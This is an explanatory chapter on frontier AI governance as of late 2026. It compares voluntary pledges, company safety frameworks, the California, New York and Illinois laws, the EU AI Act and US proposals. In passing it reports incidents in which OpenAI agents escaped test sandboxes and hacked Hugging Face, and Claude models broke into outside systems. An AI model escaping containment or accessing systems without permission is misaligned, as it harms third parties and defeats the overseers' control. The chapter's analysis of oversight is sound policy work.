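In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested the 2023 promises more systematically. They turned the eight promises into a detailed scoring sheet and marked all 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, but the average was just over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

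A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence of the protection they were looking for. Some companies with a zero may have secured their weights well and withheld the details to avoid helping thieves. But outsiders have little reason to trust a promise they cannot check, and Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish verifiable evidence of how they keep each commitment.

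In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded 12 of the frameworks that followed from the Seoul commitments against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Hardly any company had stated in numbers how much risk it would accept or specified what level of AI capability would make it pause development.

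These marks are harsh partly because the standard is demanding. Risk estimates for nuclear plants draw on decades of accident data, and nobody has anything similar for a model that might help design a virus. But a company could reach 52% by copying the best practices already in the 12 frameworks. Those practices are evidently feasible, since some company had already adopted each of them, at least on paper.

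The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies on more than their promises. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public evidence and answers from the companies that responded to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) received grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI far more capable than people. The institute campaigns for much stricter limits on AI and chose the indicators, so the ranking of the companies is probably more informative than their letter grades.

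All three exercises can identify a missing document or a vague threshold, but they are much worse at measuring what happens inside a company. OpenAI had the highest score on the White House promises, yet in 2026 its agents broke into Hugging Face and a kill switch failed when staff needed it. Anthropic had the highest framework score in 2025 and within months had rewritten its commitment to pause.

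This is the same gap that practical drift opens between a written order and what people do. An inspector would need logs, interviews and perhaps an unannounced drill to close it. Public scoring is still worth doing because it is cheap and compares every company in the same way. But it rewards companies that write well about safety, which favors large companies because they have more people to do the writing.

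### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment on 29 September 2026. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed in 2023 and 2024, were not among them. The document is two pages long and has four layers, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length:

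1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, in "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". The controls should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
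4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The structure resembles how large companies check their accounts, with a finance department, internal auditors, an outside auditor and a board committee reviewing one another's work. It improves on the 2023 text, which left open how compliance would be checked. It also covers training, where several of the worst incidents of 2026 began. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links the passage on hacking to disclosures by three of the signatories. Anthropic, for instance, had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission.

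That passage is the closest thing in the document to a rule of engagement, because an outsider could recognise a breach of it. If a signatory's model breaks into somebody's network, the controls have failed. The rest of the text is about having checks, with very little on what they should find. It sets no capability threshold and never requires a company to stop training or withhold a model.

A related weakness is that the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. A company with weak controls could pass if they worked as designed. Financial auditors avoid this problem because accounting standards come from outside the company. The six signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices, which might eventually fill the gap, but the companies being audited would be writing them.

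#### The December deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. In October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, as reported by Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on a timetable, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

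| Deadline | What each company has committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a group of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt basic in-house standards that the controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check whether the company is keeping its promises |

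The dates make the promises much easier to check. By New Year's Day, anyone will be able to ask each company to name its auditor. Oddly, the auditor has to be in place a month before the standards. The auditor has no deadline for finishing, and companies need only "aim" to hold the board meeting. The "key areas" that the new controls must monitor also lacked a full definition, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026).

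Reports differ on how firm the timetable is. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor, which broke the story, calling the accord itself "nonbinding". Semafor's description fits the facts better, because missing a deadline with no known consequence might embarrass a company, but nothing compels the company to meet it.

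### The Dumfries House Principles

The day after the companies agreed to the American timetable, King Charles hosted a reception at Buckingham Palace for ten AI principles. The principles grew out of a meeting he had called in September at Dumfries House in Scotland, followed by confidential discussions arranged by the Ditchley Foundation, a British organiser of policy conferences. LaCasse cites a BBC report that the signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) refers instead to people who "contributed", including participants from Amazon, so it is a little unclear which companies have promised anything.

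The principles call for AI to serve people and the environment, for a fair sharing of its benefits and burdens, and for "prudence at the frontier". Humans should remain responsible for the decisions with the greatest consequences, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). Part of the problem is that hardly anyone would disagree with these principles. A developer could believe it was being prudent whether it released a risky model or delayed it.

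The foundation openly disclaims any aim of prescribing a regulatory system. The principles carry no penalties, but critics could later quote them against the companies, as Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) points out. Sir John Lazar, the president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles and said engineers would still need to be clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, test and monitor systems as they change, and be ready to intervene when something goes wrong. His list is much closer to rules of engagement than the principles are.

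### What "morally binding" means

Speaking to reporters after the signing, Trump called the Joint Commitment "morally binding" and praised the "tremendous self-policing" among developers. He also described the commitment as "almost like a constitution", according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises Newsweek's coverage. In practice, "morally binding" means that the signatories owe each other and the public an honest effort, and that shame is the only penalty if they fail to make one. The executives signed in person, so the shame would at least fall on identifiable people.

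Trump preferred this to regulation because he considered the models too complex for outsiders. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he said, as Duball reports. But the accord he had just signed relies on an outside auditor to do roughly that. If outsiders can assess a company's controls for the board, they could presumably do the same for a government.

Juan Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, regards the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step", but finds that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). There is a reasonable case for starting with a voluntary agreement. Six companies agreed to outside audits within a day, while Congress had spent years failing to agree on a law.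 Nobody yet knows how to audit a frontier model well, and a voluntary scheme can be corrected faster than a statute. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the signatories also accepted that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time, which would make it awkward for them to call the same steps unworkable later.

Critics think the accord doesn't change the companies' incentives. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Alex Pascal, the executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of their unsafe decisions. Duball relays a New York Times report,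 published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face break-in, and that its executives had pressed for faster testing. The internal team that forms the accord's second layer would face the same pressure.

Tech Policy Press had similarly argued in April that the weapons specialists AI companies were hiring did work much like that of international arms inspectors, but that the companies could overrule them for commercial reasons or dismiss them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, with 193 member states, has the relevant expertise but cannot make a private company hand over its test results. The Joint Commitment names chemical threats as an area to monitor but gives no outside body a right to see the results.

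The record since 2023 mostly supports the critics, although pledges have been fairly good at getting companies to publish things, especially when the pledge set a date. They have been poor at settling disputes, such as the one over Gemini 2.5 Pro, and there is little evidence that a pledge has ever stopped a company from doing something it badly wanted to do. Companies decided on the large pauses of 2026 themselves, after incidents and alarming test results.

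A pledge could still gain some legal force indirectly, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle the commission's charges over misleading statements about privacy. A developer that advertised an independent audit it never had might face a similar case. A case over a promise as vague as "robust internal controls" would be harder to bring, and Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

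## State laws that hold developers to their own published rules: California, New York and Illinois

A company that breaks a public promise may face a case for deceiving consumers, but it can avoid that risk by promising nothing. The largest AI developers no longer have this option in California. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires each of them to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can fine a company that publishes no framework, breaks its framework, or misrepresents how it is carrying it out.

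The legislature left most of the content of the rules to the companies. An earlier bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, would have required safety tests of some models before release, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

### What California requires

The text of the law, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces, applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These large developers must publish a framework describing how they approach ten topics:

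- national and international standards, and the industry's best practices
- capability thresholds for catastrophic risk
- safeguards against the risks they find
- reviews of those safeguards before release or extensive internal use
- assessments by outsiders
- updates to the framework
- protection of unreleased model weights
- responses to critical safety incidents
- internal governance
- risks from internal use, including a model that gets round its developer's oversight

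California's requirement that developers describe their approach is not demanding. The Sanremo Handbook offers several options under each heading, but California's law provides only the headings. A developer must explain how it sets thresholds, but it can choose them, and none has to lead to a pause.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. A cyberattack that caused $900 million in property damage and injured nobody would not meet either threshold.

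A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. It can change the framework at any time without permission, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The public may learn of a weaker rule weeks after the company has started using it, and the law does not specify which version binds the company in the meantime. Anthropic's own policy requires the company to publish a change by the day it takes effect.

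The rule on releases is firmer. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it makes a new model available to outsiders. The pledges at issue in the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro had no such deadline. The deadline does not apply if outsiders get access mainly to help develop or evaluate the model, so Google might still have argued that its "experimental" release was exempt, but that argument would have been weak.

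#### Reports, whistleblowers and fines

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Large developers also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The public cannot obtain these reports or summaries. From 2027 the office must produce an anonymized annual summary of the incidents.

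Employees are the people most likely to notice when a company breaks a promise. In California, a developer may not silence or punish staff who manage the risk of critical incidents for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe what they report. If a complaint contributed to a punishment, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the person who complained every month. Engineers without safety duties must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

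Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on the severity of the breach and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that fails to report an incident as required faces no fine under the law.

Legislators weakened the bill before they passed it. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, records that they lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million, dropped contractors from the whistleblower rules and made the internal-use assessments confidential. They also added an exception for false statements that companies made reasonably and in good faith.

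### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also hold developers to their own published rules. The three laws differ mainly in how quickly developers must report, how large the fines are, and whether an outsider checks compliance.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits |
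| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. Under the bill that Illinois legislators passed in May, reports go to the state's emergency agency and the attorney general, according to a Particle News summary.

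The audit is Illinois's biggest addition. The law firm Latham & Watkins finds nothing like it in California or New York, although *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York initially passed a similar requirement. Under California's SB 53, no outsider routinely checks whether a company follows its framework, so the attorney general depends on leaks, public documents and investigations. In Illinois, an auditor will check every year, but only against the company's own standards. The audits in the Joint Commitment have the same weakness.

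Lawyers disagree about the combined effect of the three laws. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes them as an emerging patchwork. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes them as a de facto national standard, because developers will offer their models in all three states. The second description seems more accurate for the largest companies, which would gain little from keeping a separate framework for each state.

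### The advantage of a vague promise

Suppose one company's framework promises not to release a model that scores above 60% on a named hacking test until an outside laboratory has approved the safeguards. Another company promises "safeguards appropriate to the model's capabilities". Both then release equally dangerous models with equally poor safeguards and no outside approval. The first company has broken the law, while the second can argue that it thought its safeguards were appropriate. The first company's lawyers would probably advise it to make its promises less specific.

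A $1 million fine is too small to stop a profitable release, and too small to explain much of the incentive to avoid exact promises. Companies probably worry more about investigations that expose their internal documents and lawsuits in which plaintiffs quote their promises against them, and an exact promise makes both more likely.

Companies also face some pressure to write exact rules. Researchers who score the frameworks mark companies down for vagueness, and Illinois's auditors may press for exact wording because they cannot easily test whether a safeguard is "appropriate". But a company could satisfy them with exact promises about trivial things, such as how often a committee meets. To prevent this, a legislature could require companies to state a test, a result and the action that follows for every threshold, while still letting them choose all three.

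It is hard to tell how much the incentive has changed what companies write. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute's latest index found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. The timing is consistent with the incentive having an effect, but competition explains the weakening at least as well, and Karnofsky gave it as one of his main reasons for Anthropic's change.

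### Anthropic's separate document for the law

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to publish a plan for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, loss of control, and the company's response to safety incidents.

Anthropic called the document its Frontier Compliance Framework and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy for practices that go beyond the law or differ from it. OpenAI also has a separate compliance document. Keeping the two separate lets a company try stricter rules without risking a fine each time it breaks one, but it also lets the company decide which of its promises the state can enforce. If a commitment appears only in the voluntary policy, as the dated goals in Anthropic's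 roadmap probably do, breaking it is not obviously a breach of SB 53.

The attorney general might be able to get around this. SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which fairly describes the Responsible Scaling Policy, whatever Anthropic calls it. The law also bans developers from making misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, so a company that falsely claimed to follow a voluntary policy could still break the law.

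*Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) reports Anthropic's argument that SB 53 would ensure that companies' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". About two months later, the company dropped its commitment to pause. It did so openly and gave its reasons, and SB 53 would have required no more than that even if the commitment had been in the compliance document. The law makes it harder for a company to hide a broken or deleted promise, but does not stop the company from deleting one.

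### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation of a breach came within six weeks. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the company's first model to reach the High threshold for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks but treated it as High as a precaution. OpenAI listed safeguards including safety training, automated monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced abilities.

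The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's framework also required protection against a misaligned model, and found no sign that OpenAI had put that protection in place before the release. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 demands so little.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" but said a model needed the extra safeguards only if it had high cyber ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. OpenAI had explained this in the safety report published with the model. Its tests had not shown such autonomy, and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

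The company also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led the rankings for completing tasks on its own. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not think the framework was ambiguous at all.

A condition that decides whether a safeguard applies belongs in the framework, not in a report released with the first model to benefit from it. That holds even if OpenAI meant the narrower rule all along and its tests were right about the model. Under SB 53, OpenAI could easily have amended the framework and published its reasons within 30 days. The Sanremo method requires a commander who finds a rule unclear to ask his superior to clarify it, whereas OpenAI clarified the rule on its own.

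A court would have had to decide what the framework meant. The good-faith exception covers false statements but not failures to follow the framework, so OpenAI could have sincerely believed its reading and still have broken the law. SB 53 has no specific rule for resolving ambiguities in a framework. However, California courts can read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and SB 53 directs them to interpret the statute liberally to achieve its purposes. If they also read unclear frameworks against the companies that wrote them, vague promises would become riskier, and companies would have much less reason to make them.

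A court seems unlikely to settle the question soon. The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not say whether it was investigating. No public action over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed.

### The Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face exposed a different weakness. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state considered it below the law's threshold.

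Most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic damage, and the attack caused none of these. The only other kind occurs when a model uses deception to get round its developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens during a test designed to produce such deception.

KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The wording leaves some doubt about that, because OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, not whether they would deceive their developer. Even if the exclusion didn't apply, a prosecutor would have had to prove both the deception and the increased risk of a catastrophe. A reporting rule should be simpler to apply. It could require a report whenever a model enters someone else's computer system without permission, which a company could recognise within minutes of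 learning about the incident.

In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI had not supported SB 53 until after Newsom signed it. Its request came near the end of the legislative session, and it was unclear whether there was time to pass anything.

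#### California turns to older laws

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the attack in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's long-standing laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

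Bonta alleges that hundreds of AI agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that its agents had escaped. He also accuses the company of breaking its own internal policies and misleading the public about its safeguards. SB 53 allows similar claims, but the older laws offer stronger remedies. Under them, a court could order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, while SB 53 lets the attorney general seek only fines.

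The complaint also indicates how much the reporting rule may miss. It alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Some of those cases may have been minor, but the complaint also alleges that OpenAI would not give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations. Johnson (2026) also reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they are testing.

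Four nonprofit groups had filed a broader case days earlier. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Private groups cannot sue for penalties under SB 53, but they can sue under the unfair competition law if they have lost money or property because of the conduct. Groups whose systems the agents never touched may find it hard to prove such a loss.

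### Trust without much verification

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, offers the best defence of California's approach. Lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies have most of the expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies verify their claims.

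The report treats SB 53 as a first step. It finds that California still needs better ways to evaluate models, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to AI systems that could automate AI research. The state must also decide which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive. Several contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in those decisions, including one writer now at Anthropic, another at the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser at OpenAI.

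The argument about evidence is persuasive, because a legislature in 2025 could hardly have written good technical thresholds for the models of 2026. But the approach works only if public bodies can verify what companies disclose, and SB 53 does little to help them. The Office of Emergency Services can review the reports it receives, but the law gives it no right to inspect a developer's records, question its staff or test a model.

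## Rules set by an outside authority that can stop a model: the EU AI Act and the proposals of 2026

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, several powers that California's officials lack. The Commission can demand a developer's documents, test its models and require it to take a model off the market. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine a company that refuses. Three bills in the US Congress would create similar or stronger powers, but none is law. The federal government's current arrangement for examining new models is voluntary.

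### Which models the AI Act covers

The Act's heaviest duties for model developers apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. That is a tenth of California's threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It can then argue that its model is not that capable. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance after an alert from its panel of independent scientists.

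Computing power is a crude measure of danger, but a company cannot lower the number by testing its model half-heartedly.

Developers of these models have had four main duties since August 2025. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and cyberattack. For models already on the market by then, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

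### The Code of Practice

The four duties are too broad for an engineer to work from. The detail is in the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts wrote the Code after taking comments from developers, researchers and campaigners.

Companies don't have to sign the Code. Those that do can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while the rest have to show this another way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act, but the Act still binds Meta.

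A signatory first writes a safety framework, which must cover four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control over the model

The company must also look for other systemic risks. For each risk, it defines tiers in measurable terms, usually by what the model can do, and at least one tier must be above any the model has reached. The company must therefore decide in advance what it would do about a more dangerous model. It may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a margin for error.

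A company can drop a risk from its own policy but not from the fixed list, and this has already made a difference in OpenAI's documents. OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion under its own Preparedness Framework, but the separate document it wrote to comply with outside rules includes a set of risk tiers for harmful manipulation.

The company still writes the tiers. METR (2025) published an example framework, drawn mainly from this chapter of the Code, with sample wording and placeholder sections for the drafter to fill in, a little like the Sanremo menu. METR warned that it did not believe the example would reduce risks to acceptable levels. A company could fill in every section and still set its tiers so high that its models never reach them. California's law has the same weakness, but in the EU the Commission receives the full framework and can challenge it.

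#### Reports and outside evaluators

Before releasing a model, a signatory must send a report on its risks and safeguards to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. The full report may be up to 15 working days late if the company is acting in good faith and sends an interim version on time. That delay is close to the three weeks the public waited for Google's first report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the regulator would have had an interim version by the day of release. The public may still see only a summary, or nothing if the company can argue that a summary is unnecessary.

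Outside evaluators must normally test the model too. A company can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company searched early enough and found no qualified evaluators. The second exception is understandable while there are few good evaluators, but it gives companies little reason to help train more.

The deadlines for reporting a serious incident depend on the harm:

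| What happened | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the escape of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. It is longer for a death than for a cyberattack, perhaps because it takes longer to work out whether a model contributed to a death.

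A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which California's law did not require OpenAI to report, would fit best under the five-day deadline. The European rule is better designed than California's because it makes a breach of someone else's computers reportable in itself.

### When the Commission can stop a model

The Commission can first ask for documents and information. If these are not enough to establish whether a company is complying, or if the scientific panel has issued an alert, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The company must then give access to the model, which can include its source code.

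The Commission can then require the company to add safeguards if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. Where "necessary and appropriate", it can also require the company to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Act calls these demands requests, but a company that refuses one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, several hundred times the largest fine for a single violation in California, New York or Illinois.

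Before making such a request, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers safeguards during these talks, the Commission can make them binding. The company can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, so a judge could decide what an unclear rule means. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, by contrast, OpenAI interpreted its own framework.

The Commission had held these powers for four months in early December 2026, so it is too early to tell how willing it will be to use the strongest of them against a popular product. It has some reason for caution, since European businesses and hospitals would also lose access to the model.

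More fundamentally, the Commission can remove a model from the European market, but it is unclear whether it can order a company to stop training one. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Signatories of the Code promise to continue development only if the risks are acceptable, but it is uncertain how far the Commission could enforce that promise at this stage. Several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during training and testing. A recall also does little for a model whose weights anyone can download, because people keep the copies they already have.

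In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The main change would delay the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The proposal left the duties of frontier developers largely unchanged.

### Executive Order 14409

American federal policy, by contrast, has favored less regulation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the Trump administration shifted the focus from risk, President Biden's priority, to winning the AI race, particularly against China, and removing regulation it considers burdensome. By the spring of 2026, though, the White House was also worried about what new models could do to computer networks.

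President Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after several prominent technology executives objected. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) quotes his explanation: "I didn't like certain aspects of it." He signed a narrower version on 2 June.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The agencies set a threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model has reached it and is therefore a "covered frontier model".

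The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer can:

1. ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model
2. give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners
3. help the government choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure

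The phrase "up to 30 days" sets a maximum but no minimum, so a developer that gave access for one afternoon would still satisfy it. The order also doesn't specify what happens if the government finds something alarming. It expressly rules out using this section to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The order contains binding instructions, but mostly for the government itself. For example, the Department of Homeland Security must issue binding directives on how civilian agencies defend their networks. Under another section, the attorney general must give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This applies more clearly to criminals than to a developer whose agents escape by accident, because the main federal hacking offence requires intentional access.

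Like rules of engagement, the order has an outside issuer and a trigger fixed in advance, which is more than most company frameworks have. But it requires no action when the trigger is met. The trigger also covers only hacking, so a model would not meet it by giving excellent advice on making a biological virus.

The arrangement may bind companies more in practice than it does formally. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) argues that a bill requiring federal approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. A company that wants government contracts and goodwill probably doesn't feel entirely free to refuse. But informal pressure is a poor substitute for a rule, because outsiders cannot tell what the government asked for or whether it made an exception.

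### Three bills in Congress

By 4 December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. Representative Lori Trahan had revised her FRONTIER Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. Targeted News Service carried the releases on the SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts.

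All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The table follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal safety rule | No binding standards | A licence for advanced models | Binding standards set by the government |
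| Main checkpoint | Evaluation, without a general licence | Approval before release | Tests before internal use and before release |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Who can stop a model | The government | The government, including by refusing approval | The Commerce Secretary, including by emergency order |

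None of the three is described as requiring approval before training, though the SAFE AI Act comes closest. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that evaluates AI models, require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limits on the resources they use in development. A limit on computing power, for instance, could restrict a training run before it began. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Anthropic currently sets its own threshold for automated research.

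Testing a model before internal use is better than testing it before release, but it would still come too late for an escape during training, like those at OpenAI. Government evaluators inside the company would have had a better chance of noticing those escapes if they could see the training logs as well as the finished model.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Under this rule, Hugging Face would not have had to rely on OpenAI's internal policies to get compensation.

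#### A licence or an emergency stop

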